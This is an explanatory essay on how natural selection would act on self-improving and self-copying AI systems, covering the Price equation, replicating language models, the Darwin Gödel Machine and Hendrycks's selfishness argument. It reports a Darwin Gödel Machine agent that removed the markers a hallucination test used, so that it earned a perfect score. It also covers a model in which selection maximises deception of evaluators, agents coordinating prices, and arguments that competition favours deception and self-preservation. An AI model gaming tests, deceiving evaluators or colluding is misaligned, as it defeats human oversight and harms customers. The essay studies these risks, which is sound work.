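# Selection among self-improving machines, and whether one dominant agent could choose what their evolution favours

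## Selection, fitness and goals: the ideas needed

A self-improving machine is an AI system that redesigns itself or designs its successors. Because it is software, it can also copy itself, and a copy differs from the original once someone, or the machine itself, changes its code. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a research agent and lets each one write its own replacement. Some lines of replacements will finish their tasks sooner and earn more computing time. Others will spend part of their computing time on things that their designers care about but no customer pays for. After a few thousand rounds, the mix of agents will probably be very different from the original one. What determines which kinds of machine become common, and could anyone choose them?

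Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) posed the question in roughly its present form. It argued that unmanaged evolution among copyable minds might eliminate everything people value, and that only a "singleton" could prevent this. Tim Tyler, by contrast, expects living things to unite in one cooperating agent that controls its own evolution, as he writes in *Self-Directed Evolution*. His *One Big Organism* raises the possibility that natural selection would then end.

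*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

### What natural selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population changes.

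Lewontin's list requires neither a particular mechanism of inheritance nor scarcity, though people often assume both. Cultural inheritance would serve as well as genes. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under natural selection if one divides faster than the other.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, states the conditions more precisely, in ways that matter for machines. Offspring must inherit the trait, but fitness need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height brings no advantage from then on. Variation need not be random either, so machines that design their successors on purpose can still be subject to selection. Godfrey-Smith also describes a case in which every individual has exactly two offspring but selection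 still occurs, because one type produces them faster. If type A splits in two every day and type B every two days, and they start in equal numbers, there will be 32 As for each B after ten days.

Software can reproduce, but it may copy itself too exactly to produce the variation that evolution needs. A trained language model is a file of numbers, its weights, and Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes that a model which copies this file exactly will multiply without evolving. To get evolution, Hintze built very small language models that reproduce with errors. Each one carries a text that serves as its genome. When run as a program, the text trains a new model to recite it, and the recitation, including any mistakes, becomes the genome of the next generation. In one experiment, a hundred of these models received equal amounts of computation. Whatever a model did not use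 for its own training went into offspring, and the experiment rewarded nothing else. The founding design copied itself without error only 5.5% of the time. Sixteen generations later the average was 92%, and all 88 models that still worked had inherited the same two mutations from their common line of descent, one that widened the network and one that raised its learning rate.

These models had about 27,000 parameters and ran in a sealed test environment, so the experiment shows that language models can meet Lewontin's conditions but is little evidence of whether commercial ones will do so unaided. Hintze thinks reproduction by teaching offspring is technically and economically infeasible for large models for now. Large models do have lineages of another kind. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each finished model as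 an organism. Developers copy it, modify it, train successors on its outputs or abandon it, so some models leave many descendants and others leave none. On this view, training a model corresponds to the growth of one organism, and selection happens only between finished models.

### Natural selection, cultural selection and breeding

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Developers who keep one model and drop another are closer to the breeder scenario.

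The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of breeding. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes it as a procedure, designed by humans, in which AI agents modify their own code, test the resulting variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. Hintze's population is an example of natural selection. The experimenter fixed the budget and the rules of the environment, but nobody scored the models or decided which should multiply.

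In cultural selection, skills, norms, prompts or pieces of code multiply, while the number of agents carrying them may stay the same. Lo and Zhao open with a case that OpenAI announced in September 2026. A system of roughly 10,000 AI agents reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in the proof-checking language Lean. The agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. A useful lemma could spread through the whole group this way without any agent leaving a descendant. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a similar process in human culture, where songs, theories and social norms compete for attention and become better suited to human brains, though most do little for the survival of the people who pass them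 on.

Godfrey-Smith gives the distinction between breeding and natural selection no theoretical importance within biology, since preference and choice also play a causal part in many cases that people call natural. The distinction does matter for the question of who could steer the evolution of machines, but it may be hard to draw in practice. A company might write the tests that its agents must pass, while its customers' purchases determine which agents it copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

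### Goal, criterion and fitness

Anyone who tries to steer such a process has to distinguish between the goal, the fitness criterion and fitness. The goal is what the ruler or breeder wants to bring about. The fitness criterion is the property they intend to reward with more copies or resources. Fitness is how many copies or descendants a type actually leaves in a given environment, compared with other types.

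An earlier experiment by Hintze shows how far the selection criterion can diverge from fitness. To test whether rewarding speed alone would improve the replicators, Hintze drew each generation's parents in proportion to how efficiently, and therefore how quickly, they reproduced. Eventually a mutant appeared that had destroyed the genes controlling its own training, and it was extremely fast because it hardly trained its model at all. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. The mutant was the best machine of the whole run by the selection criterion, but its fitness, counted in working descendants, was zero.

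A criterion can also miss the goal while the process appears to run smoothly. Lo and Zhao model agents that generate variants of themselves, submit them to an evaluator and keep the ones that score best. If the evaluator's target is wrong, trying more variants makes the agents settle on the wrong behaviour sooner, and their measured performance improves throughout. In this model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

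The agents' goals also differ from fitness. Bostrom points out that people who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, which very few do. Human desires evolved under older conditions. The fitness function, meaning the relation between an agent's traits and its fitness in a given environment, has since changed, so those desires no longer maximise reproduction. The mismatch varies between groups. Bostrom reports an average of nine births per woman among the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, so a norm they follow for religious reasons also happens to raise their fitness.

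### The Price equation and a worked example

In the early 1970s George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, found a way to split any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, such as the share of its income that a machine reinvests, and w is fitness, the number of descendants an individual leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ on the left is the change in the mean trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. Without the bar, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its own descendants, and E is the average over all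 parents.

The derivation takes a few lines of algebra. A type that makes up a fraction q of the population will make up a fraction q × w/w̄ of the next one. Multiplying each type's new fraction by the average trait of its descendants and adding the results gives the new mean. Subtracting the old mean gives the change in the mean, which is the sum of two terms, one from the change in fractions and one from the change in traits.

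The first term of the Price equation is selection, and the second is change during transmission. In bacteria, that change comes mostly from copying errors. In machines, it also includes the effects of design and learning, because a machine may build its successor to be different from itself. Ideas also descend from earlier ideas, often from several at once. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to cases where descent is a matter of degree, so that it covers cultural selection too.

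Some biologists think the equation is empty because it is true by definition. Critics have likened it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison but answers that a child learning the game needs to hear this. On Gardner's account, the equation defines selection and leaves prediction to more detailed models. It also does not identify causes. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* warns that a trait and high fitness may both result from a third factor. For example, polite machines may multiply because the firm that builds them owns the most computers. In that case, a ruler who made every other machine polite would not change which machines spread.

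Suppose there are two types of machine. Type A reinvests everything it earns in making more of itself and grows by 10% a period. Type B spends a little on other things, such as composing music it doesn't sell, and grows by 9%. At the start there is one A for every 1,000 Bs. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.10/1.09 each period, so the two types are equally common after ln 1000 / ln(1.10/1.09) periods, or about 756. After another 756, there are 1,000 As for every B.

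Starting from a much smaller share delays A only modestly. If A begins at one per million, a thousand times rarer, the wait doubles to about 1,513 periods. Lo and Zhao prove a result of the same form for a population in a fluctuating environment. When the fitter type starts very rare, the expected wait grows as the logarithm of one over its initial share, divided by its advantage in logarithmic growth.

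To put the example into Price's terms, let z be 1 for an A and 0 for a B, so that the mean of z is A's share of the population. With exact copying the second term is zero, so selection accounts for all of the change in A's share. That share rises by about 0.0009 percentage points in the first period. Once the two types are equally common, it rises by 0.23 points a period, about 250 times as fast.

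Small changes in transmission can outweigh this advantage. If one in 110 of the A machines redesigns itself as a B each period, A's growth falls from 10% to exactly 9% and it stops gaining on B. If instead one in 100 of the B machines redesigns itself as an A, the two types draw level after about 56 periods instead of 756. A selective advantage of one percentage point is therefore decisive only if machines rarely change type, and it is an open question whether that would be true of machines that can rewrite themselves.

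How long 756 periods last depends on the speed of copying. At 10% growth a population doubles about every 7.3 periods, so 756 periods is 104 doublings of A. If the population doubles every 25 years, as a fast-growing human population might, that takes 2,600 years. Bostrom expects digital minds to copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies to need no childhood, so he puts their potential doubling time at days or less. At one doubling a day, 104 doublings take about three and a half months.

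That figure assumes that the new copies have computers to run on, which cannot remain true for long. By the time A draws level, B would have grown by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁸. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain resources only as the square of the time elapsed, far more slowly than unchecked copying would use them up. A shortage of computers stops the total from growing, but it need not slow the takeover. Hintze's population had a fixed hundred places and still changed almost completely in 16 generations. On fixed hardware, the ratio of A to B keeps shifting by the same factor every round as long as A keeps its relative advantage, and a round can be as short as the time it takes to stop one program and start another.

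## How evolution changes when machines learn from one another and design their successors

In the example of types A and B, a machine's successor was either an exact copy or a machine of the other type. A machine that understood its own code could instead make deliberate changes and judge the results before letting them spread. According to Tyler, intelligence can enter evolution at these two points. It can affect how new variants arise ("intelligent mutation") and which variants persist ("intelligent selection").

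Intelligent selection is much older than computers. In many species females watch males display and choose among them, and males that compete for mates have to decide when to fight and when to run. Tyler thinks intelligent mutation has so far occurred mostly in culture. Tyler adds that even if intelligent agents make most decisions about who reproduces, the process as a whole may not look intelligent, just as a crowd of intelligent people can behave foolishly.

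### Acquired traits and borrowed code

An animal's genes do not record what it has learned, but learning can change which genes are useful. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Tyler's example is the birds that learned to open the tops of milk bottles. The habit passed from bird to bird, and although each young bird still had to learn it, selection then favoured birds that could digest milk.

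An AI agent can write what it has learned into its own code or instructions, and all its later copies start with that knowledge. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. According to Lo and Zhao, a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial organisms would evolve far faster than living ones, both because of this kind of inheritance and because their innovations would come from design instead of random variation.

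Software also recombines more freely than genes do. Sexual reproduction shuffles the genes of two parents, nearly always of the same species, and the offspring cannot choose which half of each parent's genes it gets. A program can take just one working function from an unrelated program. The function may not work in the new program, but the borrower can test it before keeping it. In the Price equation, borrowing counts as change during transmission, as do design and learning.

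### Strategies and prompts that pass between language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would develop habits of cooperation over several generations. They used the donor game, in which twelve agents running on the same model each start with 10 units of a resource. The agents pair up each round, and one agent in each pair, the donor, may give some of its units to the other, who receives twice that amount. Everybody gains if everybody gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its own units and accepting other agents' gifts. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor directly. Donors do see how much the recipient gave in the previous round, and how that recipient's partner had behaved before that, up to three steps back, so they can reward agents with a good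 record.

In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, the six richest agents after twelve rounds survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and write modified strategies of their own. The experiment was run five times for each of three models, with ten generations in each run.

Only societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer over the generations. In each model's best run, the average share agents donated rose 4.35% a generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell 1.65% for GPT-4o. The strategies also became more elaborate. One Claude agent in the first generation opened by giving 40% and then matched an average of recent donations. An agent in the tenth generation opened with 62%, weighted the three visible donations differently, cut its gifts to anyone who had given less than 24%, and added a small random adjustment.

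The starting point mattered a great deal. Claude's agents learned to cooperate in three runs out of five. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold of initial generosity below which agents end up giving each other little, but five runs are too few to establish one, and the models are now two years old. The experiment is still good evidence that the same rules of reproduction can produce opposite cultures in populations that differ only in their underlying model or their first few strategies.

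The cause of the change is less clear. Generous agents may have survived more often, or Claude may have made each strategy a little more generous whenever it rewrote one. These two effects correspond to the two terms of the Price equation, and the experiment could not separate them. Vallinder and Hughes did notice that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and GPT-4o's newcomers less so.

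*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a short piece of text) of output. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, whose prompt they adapted from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, agents neither earned nor paid anything, and the experimenters replaced two at random each round.

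At the start, an average agent lost about the same amount per round in both markets. In the accuracy market, it got 37% of its answers right and lost about 215 units a round. In the token market, it used 309 tokens an answer and lost about 209. At either rate, it would be bankrupt by the fifth round.

By round 25, accuracy had risen to 94% in the accuracy market and fallen to 10% in the token market, where the typical answer had shrunk to 160 tokens. The surviving prompts in the token market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". No agent had worked out that short answers earned more, because the agents had no memory and got no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rule.

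Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that increase is not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting model tends to add instructions to work carefully. Up to half of the improvement in the accuracy market may therefore have come from transmission. The collapse in the token market is better evidence of selection because it went against any such tendency. In eight of the token market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

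The token market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy. However, across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more also got more answers right (correlation 0.82), because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. Selection for short answers therefore also removed correct ones. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits already well known to be linked, so that the effect would be easy to see. Other links may be harder to anticipate, and a breeder who rewards one trait could change several others without knowing it.

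### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In both of these experiments a model rewrote a text for another agent to use, while the agents' code stayed the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built agents that rewrite the code they run on. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, most changes can't be proven to help, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it.

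The process starts with one coding agent in an archive. The agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and Python code that gives the model one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then follows the same steps.

1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, with a bias towards agents that score well and have few working children.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
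3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code at all it gets 50 more, and the strongest candidates get a further 140.
5. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

The formula for choosing parents gives an agent with score α and n working children the weight

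1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. A childless agent that solves half of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that solves a fifth of them has 0.047, so the better one is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once it has nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are roughly level. No agent's chance ever falls to zero unless it has a perfect score.

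After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, while the original solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing a file by line and replacing single passages, and had started making several attempts at a task and picking the best. The table shows how simpler versions of the procedure did on the smaller sets of tasks that Zhang and colleagues used during the runs.

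| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Two of the steps leading to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score, and a procedure that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected them. The comparison is not quite even, since the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the versions without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, but the SWE-bench figure comes from a single run.

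The improvements also worked in other settings. When Zhang and colleagues switched the underlying model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code scored 19.0% and the evolved code 59.5%. This supports the idea that working code can move between lineages, at least between agents with the same design.

In Tyler's terms, the agents do the mutating, with help from o1. Selection follows a formula and a benchmark that humans wrote, so this is still breeding. Some other systems give the agents more control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of whole clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. A mediocre agent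 could therefore rank highly if its descendants perform well.

### Fisher's theorem and a tree of programs

The mathematics of self-design also leads from the individual to the lineage. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, begins with a result that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930, the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It follows from the Price equation if the trait z is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with fitness is its variance, so

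Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄ + E(w × Δw) / w̄

With exact copying, the second term is zero, and since a variance is never negative, mean fitness cannot fall. If half of a population leaves one descendant each and the other half leaves three each, mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's mean should be 2.5. A direct calculation gives the same result, because the fitter type now makes up three quarters of the population.

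The guarantee disappears once copies differ from their parents. Harris illustrates this with two fitness peaks, one tall and narrow, the other lower and broader. Suppose a typical mutation moves offspring away from the narrow peak by a distance equal to that peak's width. In the simplest version of the model, with one dimension of variation, a population there grows at only 62% of the rate possible at the top of the peak. On a peak ten times as wide, the loss is only about 5%. The population on the broad peak therefore grows faster even if that peak is 30% lower, at 0.67 of the narrow peak's maximum rate compared with 0.62. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments with viruses that support it.

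Mutations in DNA are small and roughly reversible, so a population can settle into a balance between mutation and selection. Harris expects no such balance among machines that redesign themselves. One terabyte of memory can hold any one of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs, and a program may differ greatly from the one that designed it. Harris therefore models evolution as a one-way walk on a tree. Each program is a node, the branches lead to the successors it might design, and no program appears twice. A program's code determines the probability of each successor, and humans set the program's fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing they allocate to its descendants.

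In this setting, fitness need not rise. In the simplest tree, each program designs exactly one successor, and fitness along this line can follow any sequence, including one that shrinks to zero. Human rewards for good programs can't prevent this decline if every program designs a worse one, because there is never a better successor to reward.

A quantity that Harris calls the lineage exponent determines the outcome. It is a lineage's average growth factor per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the total produced after one unit of program n and its descendants reproduce for s generations, the lineage exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. Suppose program P has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Q and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, P's line is twice as large as Q's. After three, Q's line is larger,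 by 3.375 to 3, and after twenty it is about 1,100 times as large. The exponents are 1 for P and 1.5 for Q.

Harris proves that no descendant can have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage contains the descendant's and so must grow at least as fast. Some lines fall below the exponent of the original program, and their share of the population shrinks toward zero. A lineage may not have an exponent at all, because its growth can alternate between fast and slow periods of ever greater length. Harris handles those cases with upper and lower limits. If one group's lower limit exceeds the upper limit of everything else, that group takes over the population.

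Two further conditions give stronger guarantees about fitness. Under the weaker one, every program has at least a fixed probability η (eta) of designing a successor as fit as itself. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest fitness that the tree can reach, which is a weak bound if η is small. Mean fitness can also still oscillate forever.

The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, one that can only make further exact copies. If there is an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach, mean fitness then converges to that limit and almost the whole population ends up close to it. For example, suppose the limit is 2 and η is 0.1. Programs that keep redesigning themselves lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locked lines, so together they can grow by a factor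 of at most 1.8 a generation. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.95 grow by a factor of 1.95, so they outgrow the programs that keep redesigning themselves, however those programs change.

The population therefore becomes very good at whatever humans reward, but almost none of its programs still redesign themselves. A few unlocked programs may continue to find improvements, and newer locked lines can replace older ones. This result does not hold if fitness has no upper limit. A far fitter new program can then swamp all the old locked copies, even though most of its own successors may be useless, and this cycle can repeat.

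The mathematics does not guarantee that real machines meet the locking condition. Developers could probably approximate it by keeping old versions running. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar purpose, but it keeps old agents as starting points for new changes, whereas a locked copy in Harris's model never changes again.

### When humans set the fitness

Humans want useful programs but can reward only what they can observe. Harris treats a program's usefulness as uncertain even when its fitness is known, and assumes that the population's usefulness is the sum of its members' contributions. If average usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within bounds, then under η-locking with limited fitness, the population's expected usefulness settles at the level typical of the fittest programs. This helps only if the fittest programs are useful. It also gives no protection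 if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, because a shrinking minority of other programs remains, and even a tiny minority would be enough to cause such harm.

Harris then models deception by giving each program a capability and a separate strategy for deceiving its evaluators. The two evolve independently, and fitness is the sum of what each contributes. If the best reachable capability contributes 1.5 and the best reachable deception 0.3, the highest possible fitness is 1.8, and only a program that is best at both attains it. Since η-locking drives the population to the highest fitness, it maximises capability and deception together. This conclusion assumes that deceiving well doesn't reduce a program's capability. If it did, the population might evolve less deception, or none.

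Harris suggests rewarding programs by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, because a program with no human judge gains nothing by deceiving one. Harris accepts that programs might still find ways to cheat the tests, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has already done so. Lo and Zhao describe how it got a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use, in which a model reports using a tool that it never ran. The agent removed the markers that the test used to detect the hallucinations. An automated test may therefore make misleading people less advantageous without making fitness a better measure of what they want.

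### How quickly learning and search can close a gap

Harris's theorems concern where a population ends up after unlimited time. Lo and Zhao ask how many generations a population needs to adapt when the environment changes, and whether learning and deliberate search reduce that number.

In their model every individual chooses between two actions, a and b, before it knows which will succeed. Action a succeeds with probability p, for everyone at once, and otherwise b does. Those who chose correctly leave m offspring each, and the others leave none. A lineage is described by its behaviour f, the fraction of its members that choose a. Its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

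log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f = p. This may look odd, since an individual does best by always choosing the likelier action. But a lineage whose members all chose a would die out the first time b succeeded.

Growth regret is the growth that a lineage gives up by behaving differently from this optimum:

R = p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when f = p, and near that point it grows with the square of the gap between f and p, so halving the gap removes about three quarters of the regret.

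If p changes from 0.4 to 0.6, a lineage that stays at f = 0.4 has a regret of 0.6 × log 1.5 + 0.4 × log(2/3), or about 0.081, so a lineage at f = 0.6 outgrows it by about 8% a generation. Suppose one individual in 10,000 already has f = 0.6 when p changes. How long does the population's regret take to fall to 1% of its starting value? Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between f and p, so the average gap has to shrink to about a tenth of its starting size.

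Under Darwinian evolution, individuals do not learn. The logarithm of the ratio of the adapted lineage to the other rises by 0.081 a generation on average, so the adapted minority needs about 114 generations to reach half the population and another 27 to reach 90%. The total of 141 is close to the figure of about 145 from Lo and Zhao's simulations. This time grows without limit as the initial minority gets smaller, and if no individual starts with the right behaviour, the population never adapts.

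Under Lamarckian evolution, the majority also learns and passes on what it has learned, so it no longer matters much how rare the adapted minority was. If each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap, the gap falls to just under a tenth of its original size after 22 generations (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). The simulations also give 22 generations.

Agent-directed evolution adds a search to each generation, in which the agent generates n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An evaluator keeps the best one, which then learns as before. With a single variant and ρ = 0.5, search closes a quarter of the gap on average, and learning then closes a tenth of what remains. One typical generation therefore moves the behaviour from 0.4 to 0.465. The simulated population reaches the 1% target in an average of 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with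 ten.

Lo and Zhao prove that this ranking of long-run speeds holds whenever learning is fast enough, which in the example means closing more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. With learning at 1% per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reach the target, considerably longer than with no learning. Slow learners improve just enough to avoid being outcompeted, so they remain in the population without behaving well.

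Each additional variant helps, but by less than the one before. When ρ is 0.5, even infinitely many variants can contribute little more than twice as much to the rate of adaptation as one does. An agent whose search uses resources should therefore limit the number of variants it tries, and it should try fewer when the problem is harder. If a variant takes 5% of the resources of a round of learning, the number that uses the fewest resources overall is nine when one variant could close the whole gap, five when it could close half, and three when it could close a fifth.

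All of this assumes that the evaluator's target is right. If it is wrong, Lo and Zhao's agents approach the wrong behaviour just as fast, and only selection on real outcomes can correct the population. Suppose the evaluator aims at 0.55 instead of 0.6. The agents get close to 0.55 within a handful of generations, and their regret is then about 0.005 a generation. A correctly behaving minority of one in 10,000 would need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. Small errors take longer to correct than large ones because they cause less regret, so selection against them is weaker.

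### What the two models leave out

The models differ most in what they assume about design. Lo and Zhao let every variant move towards the target, so search can waste effort but never makes an agent worse by the evaluator's standard. Harris lets a program design anything, including a failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls somewhere between these assumptions. Only 51% of the agents it generated for SWE-bench could still edit code. Lo and Zhao's calculated speeds are therefore probably too high for machines that often damage themselves, unless the machines can discard the failures with little effort.

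Neither model allows much feedback between generations. Lo and Zhao hold constant the rate of learning, the reach of a variant, the number of variants and the evaluator's target, whereas a self-improving machine would presumably become better at improving itself. Harris lets the probabilities differ between programs, so later programs can be better designers, but those probabilities cannot depend on what other programs or humans are doing.

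Harris also assumes that programs cannot recombine, merge codebases or communicate, though all of these are easy for software. In the model, a useful tool that one lineage invents therefore stays in that lineage. In practice, a lineage with poor prospects could copy the tool and recover, and the theorem that lineage exponents never rise would no longer be enough to predict its future.

A program's fitness on Harris's tree is a fixed number that doesn't depend on which other programs are present. In the donor game, how well a strategy did depended on the other agents' strategies. Generous agents did well among agents that rewarded generosity and badly among agents that kept everything. Programs may also form alliances. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tian in which an optimiser wrote strategic advice for two competing language-model agents, and the agents used it to coordinate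 their prices.

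## Whether selection would make machines selfish

Agents that coordinate their prices, as Tian's did, gain at their customers' expense. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that people should expect much more behaviour of this kind, because natural selection will act on AI systems and usually produces selfishness. Hendrycks (2024) condensed the argument into three lines of a lecture slide. With its assumptions written out, it goes like this:

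1. AI systems differ from one another, people copy some of them more than others, and the copies resemble the originals. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection therefore hold.
2. Competition between companies and between armed forces makes this selection strong enough to override much of what designers intend.
3. Natural selection favours selfish traits, except in special circumstances that will not exist between humans and much more capable machines.
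4. The AI systems that spread will therefore tend to put their own persistence and growth above human interests.

In this argument, a behaviour is selfish if it helps spread an agent's own information or that of its close relatives, often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, and so is an AI system that companies copy because it does someone's job more cheaply.

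Agents with fewer scruples have more options. Suppose one company instructs its sales agent never to break the law, and a competitor instructs the same agent never to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also commit profitable offences when it is unlikely to be caught. If it judges that risk well, it earns more. Other companies then adopt the weaker rule, even though nobody wanted software that breaks the law. Hendrycks expects competition to favour self-preservation, deception and power-seeking in a similar way.

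Biologists have two main explanations for why animals help one another. One is kinship. Hamilton's rule says that a gene for helping can spread if r × b > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings. Between a human and a machine r is zero, so kinship would not favour machines that help people. Between two identical copies of a program r is 1, so helping can spread whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Selection could therefore produce machines that make large sacrifices for one another but none for people.

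The other explanation is reciprocity, which lasts only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks doubts that humans would have much to offer machines that surpass them at everything. For now, though, people supply the computers and electricity and decide which systems to copy, so a system that serves people well is very likely to spread.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The first premise is hard to deny, because Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept it in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) but argue that it proves little, since a process can be Darwinian to very different degrees. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework of a Darwinian space, in which each population is a point and each dimension is a feature that a population can have more or less of. Wild animal populations are paradigm cases and lie near one corner. Marginal cases lie further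 away. Empires, for example, grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

One dimension is the fidelity of copying, which has to be high but not perfect. When a cell copies its DNA, it initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but proofreading and repair reduce the error rate in plants and animals to one in ten billion or less. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning how often a small change in design makes only a small difference to fitness. If most small changes are fatal, selection cannot build on them. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck.

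Descent matters too. In a paradigm case, individuals inherit their traits only from one or two parents, and the lineages form a branching tree. When companies borrow ideas from their competitors' models, the lineages mix, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection. They consider directedness the most important dimension for AI. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, so they can replace a whole design at once, which natural selection acting on random errors can't do.

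### Tierra

In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray started a population of programs that came close to the paradigm. *The Artificial Life Lesson*, an essay from the newsletter adaptivesoftware, describes the experiment. The programs ran in Tierra, a simulated computer with an instruction set of about thirty instructions. Ray chose these so that a program with a random error in it would usually still run, which in Godfrey-Smith's terms made the fitness landscape smooth. The first program had eighty instructions and copied itself into free memory. A scheduler gave each program slices of processor time, and a "reaper" deleted programs when the memory filled up. Ray didn't give the programs a task or score them.

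Within hours some of the descendants had only 45 instructions. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so a program of 45 instructions reproduces nearly twice as fast as one of 80 running at the same speed. Then parasites appeared, which had lost their own copying routine and used a neighbour's. Hosts that resisted the parasites spread in turn, and so did hyperparasites, which exploited the parasites. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such digital ecosystems have also produced deception and arms races.

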